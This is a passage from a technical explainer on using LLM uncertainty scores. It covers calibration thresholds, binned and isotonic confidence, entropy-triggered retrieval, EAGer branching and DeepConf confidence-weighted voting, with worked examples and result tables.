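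Density scores also depend on the reference set when the references are other answers to the same question. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that false answers tended to lie in sparse regions when most of the sampled answers were right. When more than three quarters of the answers were false, the true answers were the outliers.

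## Putting the scores to use during generation

A system needs a rule that turns an uncertainty score into an action. For selective generation, the rule is a threshold. To choose it, an engineer collects a *calibration set* of outputs of known quality from the target task and checks which of them each possible threshold would have rejected.

Suppose the set has 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the engineer rejects the 30 most uncertain. The accuracy of the other 70 depends on the *error-capture rate*, the share of the 20 wrong answers that are among the 30 rejected.

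| Error-capture rate | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of the remaining 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (random rejection) | 6 | 24 | 80.0% |
| 60% | 12 | 18 | 88.6% |
| 80% | 16 | 14 | 94.3% |
| 100% (perfect ranking) | 20 | 10 | 100% |

At a capture rate of 60 percent, most of the withheld answers were right. The accuracy estimate of 88.6 percent is also imprecise, because it rests on only eight errors among 70 answers. The true error rate at this threshold could plausibly be from 6 to 21 percent. A calibration set of 1,000 answers with the same proportions would narrow the range to 9–14 percent.

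The best threshold depends on what happens to withheld answers. If a person checks and corrects them, withholding an answer is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a check, the system should withhold answers that have more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Applying this rule requires a probability of error, which a raw score such as perplexity doesn't provide.

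### Performance-calibrated confidence

*Performance-calibrated confidence* is the name that Vashurin and colleagues give to their two ways of converting raw scores into expected quality, by bins or by a fitted curve. In the binned version, a new output with uncertainty u gets the average quality q of the calibration outputs in its bin B:

c(u) = (1/|B|) Σ q_i, summed over the outputs i in B

The 100 answers above might fall into these bins.

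| Rank by uncertainty | Answers | Wrong | Binned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 41–70 | 30 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 71–85 | 15 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 86–100 | 15 | 7 | 0.53 |

The 25 percent rule withholds the answers in the last two bins, which results in 30 checks and leaves eight errors. Together these give a total loss equal to 62 checks, compared with 80 for showing every answer and 100 for checking every answer.

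The third bin has a higher confidence than the second, although its answers are more uncertain. This may be chance, since one more error in the third bin would reverse the order. In the isotonic version, confidence can't rise with uncertainty, so the fitted curve would pull both bins towards their joint average of 0.86.

Vashurin and colleagues compared both versions with two simpler conversions. *Linear scaling* rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and *quantile scaling* uses the share of calibration outputs that were more uncertain as the confidence. Under quantile scaling, the answer ranked 70th of 100 gets a confidence of 0.30, although 87 percent of the answers in its bin are right. Both performance-calibrated versions predicted output quality clearly better than the simpler conversions for almost all uncertainty scores.

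Isotonic conversion left PRR almost unchanged. Binning lowered PRR by 0.375 for the number of distinct meanings among sampled answers, but raised it by 0.784 for a score based on asking the model whether its own answer is true. The improvement may have occurred because binning doesn't assume that higher uncertainty means lower quality, so it can correct a score that ranks outputs backwards.

Either conversion takes almost no computation once fitted. Most of the work is grading the calibration outputs. The fitted values can become wrong if the mix of questions changes.

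### Searching for documents when the model is unsure

A system can look for more information instead of withholding a doubtful answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, it searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. In *adaptive retrieval*, it searches only when some signal suggests that the model needs the extra information.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 adaptive retrieval methods on six sets of 500 questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and a search engine over Wikipedia. In the simplest methods, the model first answers without documents, and a small classifier uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to search and answer again.

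Other methods can search several times. FLARE searches when the probability of a token falls below a threshold, then regenerates the text until it reaches the next doubtful token. DRAGIN also monitors token probabilities, but it ignores function words and uses attention weights to write a better search query. IRCoT searches after each reasoning step that hasn't produced an answer, without using an uncertainty score.

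The table shows two of the question sets. TriviaQA questions usually need one fact, while 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require combining facts from several articles. Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer, and the other columns are averages per question.

| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | Model calls | Searches | 2Wiki accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
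| Never search | 0.636 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.318 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 0.610 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.374 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.650 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.376 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| FLARE | 0.648 | 2.1 | 1.39 | 0.424 | 3.9 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 0.666 | 4.1 | 2.06 | 0.456 | 5.8 | 2.92 |
| IRCoT | 0.608 | 2.7 | 2.74 | 0.454 | 4.4 | 4.38 |

On TriviaQA, always searching did slightly worse than never searching, perhaps because irrelevant passages misled the model. With the entropy trigger, the model searched for 22 percent of questions and reached an accuracy of 0.650. That is only seven more correct answers out of 500 than it got without searching, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in searches than for the gain in accuracy.

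On 2Wiki, the trigger searched for almost every question and did about as well as always searching, but needed twice as many model calls. DRAGIN answered 40 more questions correctly. A trigger that allows only one search can't use the results to search again, which matters when a question asks, for example, where a film's director was born.

The trigger saves money only if it fires rarely. Let a model call cost 1, a search cost s, and r be the share of questions that trigger a search. The trigger costs 1 + r(1 + s) per question and always searching costs 1 + s, so the trigger is cheaper when

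r < s / (1 + s)

If a search takes as much computation as a model call, r must be below 0.5 for the trigger to save computation. On TriviaQA, the trigger then uses the equivalent of 1.44 model calls per question instead of 2. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, r was 0.73 and the trigger would use 2.46. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to process retrieved passages, and including it would favour the trigger. The formula also doesn't cover scores based on several sampled answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues evidently leave the extra samples out of their published counts, because they report fewer than two model calls per question for some of these scores.

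Good final accuracy doesn't show that a method searches at the right times. Maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.71 for detecting questions that the model could not answer without searching, while DRAGIN had 0.46 to 0.58. DRAGIN's higher accuracy on 2Wiki therefore probably comes from its repeated searches and better queries. Entropy triggers don't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer, because the entropy is too low to start a search.

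Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained the classifiers on one question set and tested them on another. Final accuracy usually fell by less than 4 percent, but the classifiers became worse at identifying what the model knew and tended to search more often. A threshold can transfer badly without much loss of accuracy, because unnecessary searches often do little harm to the answer.

### Exploring alternatives at uncertain tokens

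Searching won't help much if the difficulty is in the reasoning. Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, and a common way to improve their answers is to generate many solutions to the same problem. This uses as much computation on easy problems as on hard ones.

*EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one solution and adds others only where token entropy is high. At each step it calculates the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. If the entropy reaches a threshold and fewer than 32 solutions are active, it splits the solution in two. One copy continues with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable.

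The copies share everything written before the split. If a 10,000-token solution splits after 6,000 tokens and both copies reach 10,000, the total is 14,000 tokens instead of the 20,000 needed for two separate solutions. An easy problem may never cause a split, in which case the model writes one solution instead of 32.

Part of the evidence for using entropy this way comes from Qwen3 4B. For each of the model's solutions, Scalena and colleagues averaged the highest 0.1 percent of token entropies. Problems with higher averages tended to have a lower share of correct solutions, with a correlation of −0.55.

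They also tested two ways to spend the saved computation. One gives it to problems that reached the limit of 32 solutions. The other gives it to problems with no correct solution so far, which requires knowing the answers, so it can be used during training but not when a user asks a new question. The table shows results on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. A problem counts as solved if at least one solution is correct.

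| Model and competition | 32 separate solutions | EAGer without answers | EAGer with answers | Tokens used without answers, relative to 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B, AIME 2025 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 53% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 46% |
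| GPT-OSS 20B, HMMT 2025 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 54% |

Token use falls consistently, but the effect on accuracy is mixed. Each competition has 30 problems, so a difference of 0.03 is one problem. The paper's headline improvement of 37 percent matches the relative rise from 0.53 to 0.73 in the first row, a result that requires knowing the answers to the problems. The baseline in that row is also weak, because SmolLM often got stuck repeating the same words when it generated separate solutions.

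A correct solution among many is useful only if the system can identify it. With majority voting on AIME 2025, the version that splits solutions but doesn't reuse the compute this saves matched 32 separately generated solutions for Qwen3 4B. It scored 0.07 lower for DeepSeek 8B and 0.03 lower for GPT-OSS 20B. Shared beginnings may hurt majority voting, since a mistake before a split carries over to every solution that branches from it.

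The entropy threshold has to be set for each model, which Scalena and colleagues did using ten example problems. When they repeated the selection 30 times with different examples from three sources, 27 runs gave the same threshold as the main experiments. All the tests used tasks with checkable answers and models of at most 20 billion parameters.

### Leaving doubtful solutions out of a vote

Majority voting normally gives every solution one vote, even if its reasoning broke down halfway. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use token probabilities to remove or down-weight such solutions. Their method, DeepConf, calculates a confidence for each position i from the k most probable tokens:

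C_i = −(1/k) Σ ln P_i(j), summed over those k tokens

The minus sign can be confusing because a high value means high confidence. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The value rises when the alternatives are very improbable. It doesn't depend on which token the model wrote.

Averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide a short breakdown, just as perplexity can hide one doubtful date in a long paragraph. Fu and colleagues instead average confidence over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and score each solution by its lowest windows, or they average over only the last 2,048 tokens. Their system keeps the most confident solutions and, for each answer, adds up the confidences of the solutions that reached it.

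Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with confidences of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two give 15, with confidences of 1.9 and 2.0. The answer 12 wins an ordinary vote by three to two, but 15 wins by 3.9 to 3.3 when each vote is weighted by its confidence.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 solutions per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them for a vote. They measured confidence on the last 2,048 tokens of each solution. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, averaged over 64 draws.

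| Model and competition | Ordinary vote | Keep the top 90%, weighted | Keep the top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

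Most of the gain comes from strict filtering. Weighting all 512 solutions by their average confidence changed the results in these six rows by at most 0.3 percentage points. Strict filtering can also make results worse, as it did for GPT-OSS 120B on HMMT. If the most confident solutions share a mistake, the filter discards the solutions that could have outvoted them. The 64 draws reduce the noise from sampling solutions, but they all use the same 30 problems per competition.

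A second version saves computation by stopping low-confidence solutions early. It generates 16 complete solutions to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any new solution that has a window with confidence below it. It stops generating solutions once one answer has 95 percent of the weighted vote. With the strict threshold on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS 120B used 84.7 percent fewer tokens than with 512 complete solutions, and accuracy was 97.9 percent, compared with 97.1 percent. Some of that saving comes from stopping at a consensus, which an ordinary vote could also do. The method still used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, which is low only compared with a very large vote.

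The benefit may also depend on having so many solutions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar filters with 128 solutions per question. The filters hardly changed the result of majority voting, except when they kept only 10 percent of the solutions. This strict filter left about 13 solutions for the vote, compared with 51 in the original experiment, and worked less well than it had there.

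### What a hosted model has to return

An engineer who runs an open model can use any of these rules, but with a hosted model the choice depends on what the service returns.

| Use | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Threshold on sequence probability or perplexity | Probability of each generated token |
| Search triggered by token entropy | Full distribution at each step, or the most probable tokens as an approximation |
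| DeepConf voting | Probabilities of the top tokens throughout the reasoning |
| DeepConf early stopping | The same, during generation, with a way to stop |
| EAGer | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens, and a way to continue from a partial solution |
| Threshold on a density score | Hidden states |

Vashurin and colleagues note that providers often return only text. Access to token probabilities can also differ between models from one provider, so it is worth checking the exact model's current documentation before building a system around them. With a reasoning model, DeepConf and EAGer would need more than the probabilities for the final answer.

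Calculating entropy from only the top tokens can also distort it. The earlier example of one token at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01 has an entropy of 2.65, but this falls to 1.40 when only the top 20 tokens are kept and their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and to 0.37 with the top five. Scalena and colleagues argue that the top 20 usually hold most of the probability, in which case the error is much smaller. A threshold must still be chosen using entropies calculated from the same number of tokens that the deployed system will use.

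If a service returns only text, a system can sample several answers and measure how well they agree. Vashurin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions, calculating PRR up to a rejection rate of 50 percent. The share of samples that gave the most common answer had an average PRR of 0.39, and the best agreement scores reached 0.42. Asking the model to state its confidence gave between 0.21 and 0.40, depending on the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, however, the best such prompt reached 0.44, compared with at most 0.32 for agreement. Sampling requires generating several answers to each question, while a stated confidence needs at most one extra request.

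### How post-training changes the probabilities

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of text in its training data. Most models that people use have also gone through *post-training*, which changes those probabilities by training the model to follow instructions or rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks prefer.

A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes the reward r while penalizing KL divergence from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result is

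P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a pretrained model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time on such questions. If r/β is 2 higher for the preferred answer than for the only alternative, the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.92. When the rewards reflect a preference for a certain style of answer, accuracy may stay at 60 percent. The answer would now pass a threshold of 0.8 that it previously failed.

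If training raised the log-odds by 2 on every question of this kind, the answers would stay in the same order, and a new calibration set would be enough to correct the threshold. If the increase varied with wording or topic, the ranking could get worse, and isotonic conversion could not fix it.

Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison of pretrained models with their chat versions. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of a score that measures how much sampled answers agree in meaning.

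| Model | TriviaQA, pretrained | TriviaQA, chat | Multiple choice, pretrained | Multiple choice, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The score ranked answers less well for the chat version in all four comparisons. Post-training may have made wrong answers more consistent, but the benchmark also used different prompts for the two versions, which could explain the difference. The score is computed from sampled text, so it provides only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

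The 2025 experiments with post-trained models show that token probabilities can still be informative after post-training. Entropy predicted only moderately well which questions the instruction-tuned Llama model could answer, and DeepConf's confidence helped select solutions from reasoning models. Neither experiment tested the same model before and after post-training, so they do not show how much information post-training removed. A model update can make an old threshold wrong even if it preserves the ranking, so an engineer should repeat the calibration after each update.
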